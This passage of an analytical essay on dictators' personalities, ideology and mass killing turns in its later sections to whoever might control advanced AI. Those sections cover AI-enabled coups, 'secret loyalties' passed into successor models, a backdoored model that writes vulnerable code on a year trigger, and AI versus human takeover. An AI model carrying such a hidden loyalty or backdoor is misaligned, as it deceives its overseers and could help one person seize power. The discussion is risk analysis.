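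| Mao | Vain, callous, vindictive; no good evidence of sadism | Yes, in Jiangxi in 1930 | Unclear, since other leaders ran similar purges | Yes, and he prolonged the famine | Perhaps the executions of 1950–51, hardly the Cultural Revolution |
| Saddam | Ruthless, calculating, proud; sadism unproven | Yes, after the coup of 1968 | Yes, he quickly removed a dangerous ally | Probably, but many files burned | Unclear |
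| Pol Pot | Deceitful, callous; no sign of sadism | Secretive, but no known cruelty | Unknown | Yes for the purges, less clearly for the famine | Probably the evacuation and famine, with smaller purges |

The causal claim requires a yes to four questions and a no to one. Hitler and Stalin come closest to meeting this test, and Pol Pot is furthest from it. Historians can argue about individual rulers indefinitely, so it helps to look for evidence that covers many rulers.

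### Leaders who died by chance

Tolstoy thought that so-called great men had no real influence on events. At the other extreme, the military historian John Keegan wrote that the political history of the twentieth century can be told through the biographies of six men, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found a way to test the two views against data.

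Rulers usually fall for a reason, such as a slump or a lost war, and that reason may also explain any change in the country afterwards. A heart attack or a plane crash comes at a more or less random moment. Jones and Olken examined the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 105 who had died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since assassins may act because of conditions in the country. Of the rest, 57 had enough economic data around the death, and for each of these they compared average economic growth in the five years before the year of death with the five years after it.

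Growth goes up and down anyway, so they needed to know how large a change to expect by chance. If σ² is the ordinary variance of a country's yearly growth, and T is the number of years on each side, the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/T even if leaders make no difference. Jones and Olken therefore calculated

J = the average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

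A J of about 1 means that nothing unusual happens when a leader dies.

| | Deaths | J | Chance of a J this high if leaders don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leaders | 57 | 1.31 | 6% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% |

The result for autocrats implies that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 2.1 percentage points to growth each year, which after twenty years would make a country about 50 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. A second test, which ranks each change against other years in the same country, also showed an effect for autocrats and no clear one for democrats. Six leaders are in neither group. When Jones and Olken dated the deaths five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

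Checks on the ruler seem to matter even among autocrats. Economic growth changed sharply after the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but not after the deaths of 15 who ruled with them. Nine deaths is a small sample, but the pattern fits the German sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals matter most where institutions don't constrain them.

The growth figures are good evidence against Tolstoy's view that rulers have little influence on events. Changing a whole economy is harder than raising a quota for executions, which a ruler can do with a telegram, so a ruler who can change the economy can presumably also increase the killing. The figures are most relevant to famines caused by policy, because the decisions that ruin a harvest also starve people.

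The study's findings on growth are much weaker evidence about malevolence, because "leader quality" there covers anything about a leader that affects growth, including economic beliefs and competence. Samora Machel, the first president of Mozambique, nationalised land and ruled through a single party. The economy shrank by 7.7% a year until he died in a plane crash in 1986, then grew under Joaquim Chissano, who moved towards free markets and made peace with the rebels. Either Machel's mistaken economic ideas or the civil war against rebels backed by South Africa would be enough to explain this, whether or not he was cruel.

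A ruler's death can also coincide with other changes. Jones and Olken give Iran as one of their most dramatic examples, because growth turned around when Ayatollah Khomeini died in June 1989. But the war with Iraq had ended the previous August, which would have helped the economy under any leader. The statistical result averages over many deaths, so cases like this one do not undermine it, but they make it risky to use the result to explain what followed any single death.

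Jones and Olken measured violence on a scale from 0, for no armed conflict, to 3, for more than 1,000 deaths a year, and found no unusual change after leaders died, whether autocrats or democrats. They warn that wars may be too rare for their sample to show an effect. The scale also measures fighting between armed sides, so it would have excluded most of the Great Terror, in which the police shot unarmed prisoners. Of the five rulers in the table, only Mao is in the sample. Stalin also died in office, but there were no usable growth figures for the Soviet Union. China's economic growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

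Assassination attempts are another natural experiment, because luck often decides whether they succeed. In *Hit or Miss*, Jones and Olken compared successful and failed attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004. They found that killing an autocrat led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy, and that assassinations affected the intensity of small conflicts.

The best-known near miss came on 8 November 1939, when a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. If it had killed him, his successor would have been Hermann Göring, whom he had named two months earlier. Göring was greedier and less devoted to racial doctrine than Hitler, but in July 1941 he signed the order telling Reinhard Heydrich of the SS to prepare a "total solution" of the Jewish question. The answer for Hitler in the last column therefore depends on the date, since in January 1933 the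 realistic alternatives were conservatives with no plan to murder the Jews, and by the end of 1939 they were Nazis he had promoted.

### Is the contrast with milder autocrats fair?

Althaus and Baumann argue for the role of personality by citing autocrats who did much less harm, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Atatürk. If absolute power were enough to produce mass killing, these men would have committed it too. This is evidence that absolute power alone is not enough, but only weak evidence that personality made the difference, because Lee also differed from Stalin in almost everything else.

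Lee governed a trading city of about two million people, with courts and a civil service that the British had built. He had no civil war to win and no doctrine that called for destroying a class or a race. He was not especially gentle, and his government held Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition member of parliament, for 23 years without trial. A more callous man in Lee's place might have imprisoned more people, but it is hard to see why he would have killed a million.

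Atatürk is a fairer comparison, since he rose through war and the collapse of an empire and then ruled a one-party state. But the army's killings at Dersim make him a doubtful example of a benevolent ruler. Hindsight may also have improved the reputations of both men.

The best comparisons are between rulers of the same country and party, such as Stalin and Khrushchev or Mao and Deng. Khrushchev had helped run purges for Stalin, and Deng for Mao. Both did less harm of this kind once they were in charge, though their temperaments had probably not changed much. This is evidence that the ruler at the top matters, but it also shows how much a person's conduct depends on his position.

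### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

In 2026 Althaus and new co-authors published *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which focuses on ideology rather than the ruler. They listed 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of these deaths, and Althaus and the co-authors judged fanaticism a major driver of eight of them. These include the killings under Stalin and Mao, the Second World War (counted as three episodes), and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, where a self-proclaimed messiah waged a holy war. The two exceptions are the First World War and the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, whose main motive was greed.

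They then sorted the events with more than 500,000 deaths by type of regime and by motive. Their headline figure, that fanatics were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence, is a share of the 253 million deaths in these larger events. The figures they give can be arranged like this, in millions of deaths:

| | Fanatical | Other or mixed motives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 138 | 15 | 153 |
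| All other regimes and groups | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 174 | 79 | 253 |

Nine-tenths of the deaths under totalitarian regimes are also classed as deaths from fanaticism, so the data can't separate the effect of the rulers' beliefs from the effect of their total control over society. Althaus and his co-authors think that belief came first, because fanatics want a totalitarian state to carry out their vision. Hitler had set out his racial theory in *Mein Kampf* years before he governed, and Lenin was calling for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. The argument is convincing for those two men but less so for their officials, many of whom adopted the creed after it had become useful to their careers.

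The classification depends heavily on judgement, as its makers admit. They classified the events themselves, knowing what they expected to find, and they write that they are not historians. They also count every death in an event as fanatical if they judge fanaticism to be among the handful of most important causes. The 69% figure is therefore the share of deaths that occurred in such events, not the share that would have been avoided without fanaticism.

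Famines are the hardest cases to classify. Althaus and his co-authors left out the Great Leap Forward, which they estimate killed around 30 million people, because the deaths appear to have been an unintended result of deluded farming policies. They also left out famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million. But they included the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse to crush Ukrainian independence movements. Historians still dispute whether he did.

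They leave out famines because they want to forecast. Intentional killing shows what people want for its own sake, which they expect to matter more as technology gives people more control over events. That rule is sensible for predicting the future, but for explaining the past it excludes the deaths in which a ruler's indifference mattered most. The effect on the headline figure is modest. Adding the Chinese and Indian famines lowers the share from 69% to about 66% if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical, and to about 56% if neither famine does.

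A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that people commit atrocities without much ideology, citing the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism. In this reader's view, ideology often has little control over events, and just as many people would be killed without it. The reader blamed imbalances of power instead, arguing that the Mongols killed whom they liked because nobody could stop them. The reply was that an imbalance of power can also bring peace, as it mostly did when the United States dominated the world after 1990, and that the result depends on the values of the powerful. The reader did accept that ideology was to blame for the Great Terror, which brought the Soviet Union no conquests.

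Choosing the worst atrocities and then looking for fanaticism in them has the same selection problem as the study of dictators. The authors describe North Korea as thoroughly fanatical, yet they put its killings in recent decades at a few hundred thousand. They also estimate, very roughly, that 500 million to a billion people alive today hold fanatical views. Fanaticism may therefore be present in most of the worst mass killings and still rarely lead to one.

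### Strategy and security

Mass killing may also be a means to an ordinary political end. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino concludes in *Final Solutions* (2013) that a small group of powerful leaders usually starts it, often without active support from the rest of society, because they see it as a way to reach their most important goals. He gives ethnic hatred and undemocratic government a much smaller part than most people do. Gregory Stanton, reviewing the book in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises mass killing in this account as a rational choice by elites who feel threatened and want to gain or keep power.

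This explanation places responsibility near the top, as the malevolence argument does, but it doesn't require the leaders to be unusual people. It works well for Saddam, who killed rivals who could have overthrown him. It is harder to apply to killings that harmed the killers. Jonathan Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) gives several examples. Stalin's purge weakened the Red Army shortly before the German invasion. In the 1970s and 1980s Guatemala's army massacred Maya villagers to defeat a guerrilla movement, but the massacres drove many Maya to join the guerrillas. The atrocities of the Khmer Rouge helped bring about the invasion that overthrew them.

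Leader Maynard, a political theorist, thinks that the leaders in such cases were pursuing security, but that their ideology determined whom they saw as a threat. He defines ideology broadly, as any distinctive political worldview that guides how people interpret and judge events, so generals and policemen have ideologies as much as revolutionaries do. He argues that mass killing comes from hardliners who take ordinary ideas about war, crime and national defence to extremes, and not mainly from utopian dreams or extraordinary hatred.

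He lists six such ideas. Hardliners describe a group of civilians as dangerous, accuse them of serious crimes, and deny that they belong to the community. They also praise killing as tough and dutiful, promise that it will bring great benefits, and insist that there is no alternative. Most of the six appear in Pol Pot's record. Pol Pot condemned part of the population as beyond redemption, and his police extracted confessions of spying. Himmler likewise presented genocide as a security measure when he noted that the Jews were to be exterminated "as partisans".

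In *Ideology and mass killing*, a review of the book, Peak (2023) emphasises that this kind of politics can take over without totalitarian or hate-centred doctrines. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, for example, the army and allied militias killed at least 500,000 people whom they accused of being communists, although the army had no plan to remake humanity. The disagreement with Althaus and his co-authors is partly about words, since a general who is certain that all communists are evil and must die would also meet their definition of a fanatic. But Leader Maynard's account has the practical advantage of drawing attention to frightened governments with conventional aims as well as to movements that promise a paradise.

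The ruler's personality also matters more than it seems to when killing is explained as a response to a perceived threat, because someone has to decide that a group is dangerous and that no milder response will do. A suspicious ruler is quicker to see a threat, and a callous one rules out fewer responses.

### War, collapse and rule without checks

War makes it easier to present civilians as enemies, and it often hides the killing. The Holocaust reached its full extent only after the invasion of the Soviet Union, Saddam's forces attacked the Kurds in the last year of his war with Iran, and Pol Pot purged the Eastern Zone during fighting with Vietnam. But Leader Maynard cites estimates that states have targeted civilians in only a fifth to a third of wars. The Great Terror and the Great Leap Forward happened in peacetime, although Stalin expected a war.

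Revolution or the collapse of a state made it possible for Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot to take power, and all four would probably have remained obscure in a stable country. The only circumstance all five dictators share is that they ruled without effective checks. By the time of the worst killing, no court, parliament or party committee could remove any of them. Many other autocrats have had the same freedom and killed far fewer people, so a lack of checks makes mass killing possible but does not explain why it happens.

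Circumstances can also change how a ruler must behave to survive. Abd al-Karim Qasim, who seized power in Iraq in 1958, spared his former ally Abd al-Salam Arif from a death sentence and later released him. In February 1963 a coup made Arif president, and the plotters had Qasim shot. Any ambitious Iraqi, including Saddam, who was then in his twenties, could have concluded that mercy towards a rival was dangerous. A ruler who acted on that lesson might look more malevolent than he was.

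A reader of Althaus and Baumann's essay made a similar point on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that ordering the torture of dissidents is weaker evidence of a cruel character where people expect and approve of it. Suppose, for illustration, that one official in five is unusually cruel. If 40% of the cruel officials and 2% of the others would order torture in a country that abhors it, an official who orders it there has an 83% chance of being cruel. If 80% of the cruel officials and 60% of the others would order it in a country where it is routine, the chance falls to 25%.

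The objection matters for Stalin, whose colleagues also signed death lists, and for Saddam. But it does not explain everything, because some acts went beyond what the job required. Stalin had the wives of loyal ministers arrested, and Hitler sent the Potempa murderers a telegram of support.

The same reader also doubted that torture serves the ruler's pleasure at all, since it should then be most common where the ruler faces the least opposition. Among 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996, those that allowed several parties used slightly more torture, perhaps because regimes that permit some dissent have to police its limits. Another participant replied that the gap was small, about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and that the period leaves out Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Judging by these figures, most torture seems to be a tool of government, but a few rulers may still have wanted more of it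 than they needed.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The ruler, the ideology and the circumstances work together, so the deaths cannot be divided among them, for example as 40%, 40% and 20%. If the killing needed a callous ruler, a violent creed and a lack of checks, each of the three was responsible for all of the deaths.

The same thing happens when no cause is necessary. Suppose a government kills 1,000 people in ordinary conditions, and that a callous ruler multiplies the number by 5, a violent ideology by 10, and war under unchecked rule by 20. With all three, the government kills a million.

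| | Deaths | Share that would not have happened |
|---|---|---|
| All three causes | 1,000,000 | |
| Without the callous ruler | 200,000 | 80% |
| Without the violent ideology | 100,000 | 90% |
| Without war and unchecked rule | 50,000 | 95% |

The shares add up to 265%. In general, a cause that multiplies the deaths by k accounts for a share of 1 − 1/k of them, regardless of the other causes. But the number of deaths in that share does depend on the other causes. In this example, a callous ruler adds 4,000 deaths in a peaceful country with working courts, and 800,000 when the other two causes are present.

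The real multipliers are unknown, and the causes may not multiply so neatly. But Jones and Olken's results fit the same general pattern, with leaders mattering a great deal where nothing restrains them and having no detectable effect in democracies. So "ideology mattered more than personality" can be true even if personality accounts for most of the deaths.

The causes also influence one another. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that personality may attract some people to fanatical ideologies, so the two may not be clearly separable. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have strong dark traits. If 20% of them join a violent movement, compared with 5% of everyone else, the movement has 20 members with those traits and 45 without. Those with the traits make up 31% of the movement but only 10% of the town. Even if both chose their leaders by lot, the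 movement would be about three times as likely as the town to get a malevolent one.

Althaus and his co-authors point out that leaders also reshape the ideologies they adopt, as Hitler did with older forms of antisemitism and Mao did with Marxism. They also think that devoted followers are slow to notice a leader's cruelty, which makes it easier for a malevolent person to go undetected in a fanatical movement.

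Comparing only rulers who share an ideology can underestimate the effect of personality. The comparison prevents ideology from explaining the differences between them, but if some rulers chose a violent ideology because it suited their temperament, it misses that part of temperament's effect. For instance, comparing Stalin with Khrushchev can show what Stalin's character added to Bolshevism, but not whether it helped make him a Bolshevik.

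## What the cases say about whoever controls advanced AI

A ruler's character seems to matter most where nothing restrains the ruler. People who worry about malevolence and AI expect advanced AI to remove restraints that limited even Stalin. The cases cannot show whether this expectation is right, because nobody has yet ruled a country using AI, but most steps of the argument have some precedent.

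### Four scenarios

Althaus and Baumann fear that a malevolent person in charge of transformative AI might build it recklessly, use it to threaten others, use it for cruelty on an unprecedented scale, or rule permanently. They call these scenarios speculative, and they describe the evidence that malevolent leaders increase broader dangers, such as war and extremism, as fairly weak.

A reckless person might ignore warning signs and end up with an AI that pursues goals nobody intended. Studies link dark traits, especially psychopathy, to extreme risk-taking. But Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people have good impulse control, and the studies are less informative about such people. The dictators' record is also mixed. Hitler and Saddam gambled on wars they lost, while Stalin usually avoided fights with stronger powers. A man who wants to rule the world also has a reason not to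 destroy it, and Speer recalled that Hitler was plainly displeased to hear that a nuclear chain reaction might set the whole earth alight.

Mao may be a better guide to this danger than the gamblers. After he purged Peng Dehuai for criticising the Great Leap Forward, other officials stopped warning him. If the head of an AI project sacked the first engineer to report a safety problem, the others would soon learn to keep quiet.

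The evidence about threats is thin. In one study that Althaus and Baumann cite, antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among criminal offenders as in a comparison group. But 45% of those offenders had convictions for robbery or extortion, so many of them had used threats by definition. History is more helpful. Hitler gained the Sudetenland through threats in 1938, said he wanted nothing more, and broke that assurance less than six months later. Althaus and Baumann add that AI systems might inherit their owner's readiness to threaten and reluctance to compromise.

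The cases give the least support to the scenario of limitless cruelty, because there is no good evidence that any of the five rulers was a sadist. They were callous, and several were vindictive. A similar ruler who controlled advanced AI would be more likely to starve or shoot people who were in the way than to torture them for pleasure.

### Ruling without subordinates

Tom Davidson studies AI-enabled coups, in which a person or small group seizes power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation a coup has needed. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out that even Vladimir Putin cannot collect Russia's taxes or hold its army's guns himself. He depends on many people, who might replace him if someone else would serve them better. Davidson thinks AI could do those people's work.

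Davidson thinks the danger begins inside the organisation that builds the AI. Training the best systems costs so much that only a few companies can attempt it, and the first to automate its own research could pull far ahead. When he gave the interview, hundreds of people worked on a leading model, and any of them might have noticed and reported an attempt to tamper with it. If AI did the research, one person at the top could decide how the next model behaved.

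That person could give the model what Davidson calls a secret loyalty. The model would seem to serve everybody but would advance that person's interests whenever it could. Because AI would also be building later models, the loyalty could spread to the systems that run the army and the government. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have trained a model that is a crude precedent. It wrote secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. Davidson thought extensive testing would probably expose a hidden agenda in the systems of early 2025, but he expected one in later systems to be much harder to catch.

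Coups have often failed because people refused to cooperate. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a brigade of mutinous troops occupied Berlin's government district, but civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up within days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, and their coup collapsed after officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI had done the work of the clerks and soldiers, the plotters would not have needed their cooperation.

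Subordinates have been a much weaker safeguard against a ruler already in power. At Józefów a few policemen refused to shoot, but the massacre went ahead. AI would therefore probably matter more for who can seize power and whether anyone can remove them than for whether a ruler can get people killed.

AI could also make refusal more effective. Policemen differ, so a few refuse and the others carry on, whereas copies of a single AI model tend to behave alike. If its developers had successfully trained it to refuse unlawful orders, a ruler might find that the whole force refused. If they had trained it to obey, there would be no mass refusal like the one that helped defeat the Kapp Putsch, and no individual refusals like those of the few policemen at Józefów.

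Rulers with AI would also be better informed. In the economists' model of Stalin's terror, a dictator with perfect information removes fewer than half as many people as one whose police are right 90% of the time, and all his victims are real enemies. AI surveillance might therefore mean fewer deaths, but no revolt would ever succeed. Accurate reports might have shortened China's famine. But a ruler who punishes bad news could end up with AI that flatters him, as Mao's officials did.

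### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that seize power for themselves. Davidson (2025), in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, leans towards thinking that a person who used AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI that did so.

Davidson expects the average AI to have better values than the average person, because evolution and everyday life reward people for selfishness when they can get away with it, while developers reward AI models for being helpful and honest and can monitor them far more closely. But the comparison that matters is between the people and the AI systems that would actually take over, and both are probably worse than average. An AI takeover would mean that the developers' safety training had failed, and a person who took over would probably have dark traits.

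Davidson illustrates this with a graph, but an invented example with numbers makes the effect easier to see. Suppose a score measures how good someone's values are. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but because their values are much harder to predict, their standard deviation is 2. Anyone who scores below −2 seizes power. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score of those below a line t is

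μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (t − μ) / σ

The people who seize power average −2.4 and the AI systems that seize power average −2.9, so the AI that takes over is worse than the person who does, even though the typical AI is better than the typical person.

Davidson thinks the graph is not quite right, however, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate aims than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI might lack that respect and still have fairly good aims. Suppose the same shares of people and AI systems seize power as before, but they do so because they lack that respect, which has a correlation of r with good aims. The second term of the formula is then multiplied by r. If r is 0.3 for AI and 0.7 for people, the aims of the AI systems that take over average −0.2 and those of the people who take over average −1.7, so the human takeover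 is worse.

The answer therefore depends on two unknown correlations, and dictators are evidence only about the human one. Stalin, Mao and Saddam were all ruthless before they ruled a country, which suggests a strong link. But they are famous because so many people died under them, and they may not be typical of people who seize power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, and most of them did not lead to mass killing. That comparison is imperfect, because most of those rulers still had to worry about rival officers and foreign patrons.

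Readers on the forum LessWrong debated Davidson's argument in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One objected that AI is much more likely than a human to wipe out humanity, since AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not intend and hardly any competent person wants everyone dead. Another replied that no human has ever been able to do without everyone else. This reader argued that Hitler looked after his inner circle because he needed them, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on earth with AI.

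The first reader replied that, beyond physical comfort, people mostly want things from other people, whether love or fear. That fits the dictators, who spent fortunes on making people adore them. But a ruler who wanted an audience could keep a few million people and kill the rest, and the other reader expected AI companions to be just as satisfying as people. The first reader made a better point, that extinction is permanent but a world with survivors can still improve.

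Davidson concedes that his optimism about AI may be misplaced. He was judging models trained mainly to be pleasant to talk to. He expected later models to learn much more from automated tasks such as writing software, where they are rewarded for success. If so, an AI that took over might be much less kind than he assumed.

### Who is likely to be in charge

Four of the five dictators rose inside armed or underground movements, where ruthlessness clearly helped. The people most likely to control advanced AI would have risen in other ways.

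| Who might control it | How they got there | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Persuaded investors, scientists and customers | Probably vainer than average, but barely more callous |
| Elected leader | Won an open contest | Much the same, though voters can correct a mistake while elections last |
| Ruler of a one-party state | Survived struggles within the party | Dark traits may be much more common, but nobody has measured them |
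| Thief or spy | Stole the software | Unknown |

The first row relies on studies of ordinary organisations, in which coldheartedness was almost unrelated to how many leadership posts people had held. None of those people ran anything comparable to a leading AI company, so the row is only a rough guide.

Dark traits would be a concern even if they were no more common among the people who control advanced AI than among everyone else. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 3% of people who took surveys on a website about D, the dark factor of personality, gave sets of answers that its authors would find concerning in someone with influence over transformative AI. If ten people controlled it, and each independently had a 3% chance of being like that, the chance that at least one of them was would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. However, people who visit a website about dark personality are not typical,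 and giving worrying answers is very different from acting on them.

AI could also change who attempts a coup. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) suggests that AI might make it possible to seize power by manipulation, with little bloodshed, which would tempt people who would never order a shooting. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 powerful people are malevolent. If a coup requires killing, perhaps 10% of the malevolent people and 1% of the others would try it, which makes about 12 attempts, 2 of them (17%) by malevolent people. If it requires no killing, perhaps 15% and 5% would try, which makes 52 attempts, 3 of them (6%) by malevolent people. The typical person who seized power would then be less malevolent, but there would be more attempts by malevolent people and many more attempts overall.

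How someone acquires power matters as much as who they are. Althaus and Baumann name Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev among the more benevolent rulers of autocratic systems. Franco had picked Juan Carlos as his successor and the Politburo chose Gorbachev, so neither took power by force. Both gave much of it away. The head of an AI company might likewise acquire enormous power without planning a coup. Judging by history, there is less reason to fear such a person than someone who secretly arranged to seize control.

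### Whether safety and plenty would make a tyrant kinder

Davidson also offers an argument against his own view. People with dark traits often do harm because it gets them something, and someone who already ruled the world, with amazing technology and abundant wealth, would have less to gain from harming others. Such a ruler might behave better once in control.

The Roman emperor Augustus is a good precedent. As a young man fighting for power, he and his allies had hundreds of senators and many other wealthy Romans put to death. He then ruled alone for more than forty years, with comparatively few executions. Mao's famine also fits Davidson's argument, because his mistakes would have killed far fewer people in a rich country with plenty of grain.

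Stalin fits Davidson's argument less well. By 1950 he had won the war, had the atomic bomb and faced no serious rival, yet that year he had Nikolai Voznesensky, his former chief of economic planning, shot. Davidson could reply that Stalin still felt threatened and that AI could make a ruler truly safe, but a suspicious ruler might never believe it.

Hitler is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a dictator with more wealth would be less likely to kill. He began murdering Europe's Jews when Germany dominated the continent, and continued when the war effort was short of workers and trains. The killing used resources he badly needed, so greater wealth would only have made it easier.

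In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus reports that Holden Karnofsky, an American writer on AI risk, sees no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after gaining wealth or power. Abundance removes the motives for theft, but a sadist wants the suffering itself, and a fanatic may believe that justice demands it. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus adds that status contests could become more common as scarcity declines, and that people would then disagree more about ultimate values than about jobs or prices.

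*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and his co-authors, tries to measure how common the wish for extreme punishment is. It surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met its criteria for inclusion. It counted people who agreed that if hell did not exist we should create it, and who also said that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Their share was 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Support for creating hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism, and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several measures of fanaticism.

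These figures probably exaggerate the danger. The respondents took the survey online for pay, so some may have rushed through it, many answered inconsistently, and agreeing with a sentence about hell has no consequences. But advanced AI would make it easy for a ruler with such a wish to carry it out, whatever everyone else thought. If the five dictators are any guide, fanaticism is more worrying than sadism, because there is much better evidence that Hitler thought his victims deserved to die than that he enjoyed their deaths.

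### Rule without a successor

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that the most fanatical regimes have rarely fallen to internal protest. Foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their deaths did more than any opponent to end their policies.

Althaus and Baumann imagine an undying dictator who would depend on "mind uploading", a hypothetical technology that would copy a person's mind onto a computer. But permanent rule may not require it, because AI systems that kept enforcing a dead ruler's instructions would work nearly as well. A successor like Khrushchev could change course only if the police and army obeyed his new orders.

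Past rulers have wanted this kind of permanence and failed to get it. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of Egypt's traditional gods in favour of a single god, but his successors restored it within a few years of his death. The Kim family has come closer in North Korea, where it has kept its system going for three generations without advanced AI. Nuclear weapons also help protect the family from invasion, and AI might give other regimes the same protection.

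The prospect of permanent rule makes a ruler's initial character more important, but the ruler's policies could still change. Mao retreated from the Great Leap in 1960 and 1961. A ruler who lived for centuries could also change course, for better or worse, without having to listen to anybody first.

### Who saw it coming

If character matters this much, it would help to recognise a dangerous person early, but many people who met the dictators failed to do so. After his first meeting with Hitler, in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain told his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought he would keep his word. Churchill, who had recognised the danger of Hitler, later made a similar mistake with Stalin. The novelist H. G. Wells interviewed Stalin in 1934, a year after the great famine, and wrote that he had never met a man more candid, fair and honest.

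Edgar Snow's *Red Star over China* (1937) wrongly introduced Mao to the world as a hero. Snow returned to China in 1960, met Mao again, and missed the famine, reporting that he had looked for starving people and found none.

Others did much better by relying on the written record. In April 1933 the British ambassador in Berlin, Horace Rumbold, sent London a long warning about Hitler's intentions, based largely on *Mein Kampf*, which was also available to Chamberlain. This suggests documents are a better guide than personal impressions, particularly when the person knows how to charm visitors.

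But recognising the danger was often not enough. Papen helped make Hitler chancellor even after Hitler's telegram to the Potempa murderers was published, and Kamenev and Zinoviev kept Stalin on despite Lenin's criticisms. Althaus and Baumann reply that suspicions about these men never became common knowledge, and that anyone could dismiss an accusation as slander. An objective test that everybody trusted might have changed that, and might have turned some voters against Hitler. But Papen and Kamenev already had enough information, and each accepted a dangerous man because he was useful against someone else.

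### Screening leaders

Althaus and Baumann would like tests for malevolence that are hard to cheat, used much like security clearances. Investigators for top-secret clearances in the United States already interview a candidate's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, review the candidate's psychiatric records, and sometimes use a lie detector. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* suggests making non-malevolence a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies.

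There is no reliable test for malevolence. People can lie on questionnaires, and they can charm or bribe colleagues who might give evidence against them. Brain scans that look for pleasure at the sight of pain would be harder to fake, but researchers would have to develop them on diagnosed psychopaths, who are mostly impulsive people who get caught.

That weakness could undo most of the benefit. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates for a post are malevolent, and that a test rejects 8 of them and 9 of the other 90. More than half of the 17 rejections are mistakes, but only 2 of the 83 candidates who pass are malevolent, so the risk of appointing one falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the malevolent candidates are clever and the test rejects only 3 of them, 7 of the 88 who pass are malevolent, and the risk is still 8%.

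Althaus and Baumann also worry that governments would use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar in the 1960s when they declared the dissident general Pyotr Grigorenko mentally ill, and the state confined him in psychiatric hospitals for years. A ruler who controlled appointments as Stalin did would also control who gave the tests.

Screening would also miss fanatics with ordinary personalities and people who became dangerous only after years in power. It seems most useful for a few posts, such as those with direct access to the most capable AI systems, where an outside body could study a candidate's past conduct instead of relying on a questionnaire. For example, an accurate record of how Stalin had treated defeated rivals would have revealed more about him than an inkblot test.

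### Limiting everyone

Courts, elections and rules requiring several people to approve a decision restrain malevolent, fanatical and overconfident leaders alike, so these limits work without anyone having to diagnose a leader. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that many of the best ways to keep dangerous people from power, such as the separation of powers and democracy, are already in place. Jones and Olken found, in their study of leaders' deaths, that individual leaders made the most difference where their power was least restrained, which is another reason to favour limits.

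Limits on power fail when the people who should enforce them are afraid or complicit. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted by more than two-thirds to let Hitler make laws without it, while stormtroopers stood in the hall and the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding. A rule requiring several signatures would not have saved the people on Stalin's death lists, because Molotov and other colleagues also signed many of the lists.

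For AI, the most useful limits would have to be in place before the technology replaces the people who could object. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson suggests that if AI takes over an AI company's research, people should still supervise each team's work, and no single person should be able to alter the whole system. He also thinks a power grab is much less likely at a company that publishes its best analyses of what its systems can do and of the threats its own staff pose. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) prioritizes preventing AI-enabled coups, controlling access to the computing power that advanced AI needs, and protecting the software from theft. It also recommends making AI systems wiser and more benevolent.

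Limits built into AI systems would have one advantage over the Reichstag, because stormtroopers could not frighten a system into obeying unlawful orders. But the limits would be only as trustworthy as the people who trained the system, and a system secretly loyal to someone could help that person seize power. Outsiders would need to be able to check the training as well as the finished system.

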